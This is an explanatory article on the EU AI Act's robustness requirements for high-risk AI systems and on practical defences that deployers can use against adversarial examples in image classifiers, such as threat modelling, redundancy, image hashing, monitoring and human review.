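The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a summary without legal force, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Paragraph 5 of the article, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces in full, calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a mistake, so what a provider has to do depends on the risk.

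These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The National Law Review lists law enforcement among the stand-alone uses and medical devices among the products. The Act instead leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account in future.

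Article 15 doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum score. Technical standards and measurement methods are meant to fill in these details, and until they exist, a provider has to justify its own choice of tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the article's wording and aims to inform those standards and methods. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests keeping records of error rates and of robustness tests under difficult conditions.

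In the United States, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, gives developers a shared vocabulary for attacks and defences. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a minimum level of robustness.

### What can a deployer do?

The first step is to write down a threat model: who might attack, what they know about the classifier, how often they can query it, what they can change, and what they stand to gain. In the insurance example, the attacker takes the picture, probably knows the type of network, and has to keep the patient recognisable, so tests should include different camera angles as well as faint perturbations. Someone attacking a road sign can't change individual pixels but can cover the whole sign. Without a threat model, a developer may sacrifice accuracy for robustness against the wrong attack.

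Adaptive testing can find weaknesses before an attacker does. It should include simple attacks such as cropping, rotation and drawn lines, and the deployer should repeat it whenever the model changes. It still gives only an upper limit on robustness.

Redundancy, such as checking a camera against a map, forces an attacker to defeat both. Suppose each misses 1% of stop signs and their errors are independent. Both then miss the same sign 0.01% of the time. If stickers make the camera miss 90% of the signs that carry them, the car still misses only 0.9% of those signs, because the stickers don't affect the map. A second network using the same camera would help much less, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. Radanliev, Santos and Maple reviewed the literature in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* and concluded that no single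 defence protects every part of an AI system that acts on its own decisions.

Controlling the inputs can rule out some attacks. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a medical scanner could compute a hash, a short code derived from the image file, at the moment of capture and store it securely. Changing even one pixel produces a different code, so an investigator could later tell that someone had altered the file. A hash can't reveal a patch on the lens or a tilted camera, because those change the picture before the scanner computes the code. Limiting queries and delaying answers slow black-box attacks but do nothing against a perturbation that someone prepared on a substitute network.

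Monitoring won't stop the first successful attack, but it can limit how long an attacker benefits. For example, an insurer could look for clinics that report far more melanomas than others with similar patients. This would expose systematic fraud no matter how a clinic altered its images.

Human review works best when the reviewer judges the image before learning the classifier's answer. A faint perturbation can change how the ​network classifies a mole but hardly affects what a dermatologist sees. Reviewers also need to check some of the classifier's confident answers. If they check a random 2% of cases and a fraudster submits 100 altered images, there is an 87% chance that they will see at least one. They may still be unable to say the classifier's answer is wrong if the fraudster chose only borderline cases.
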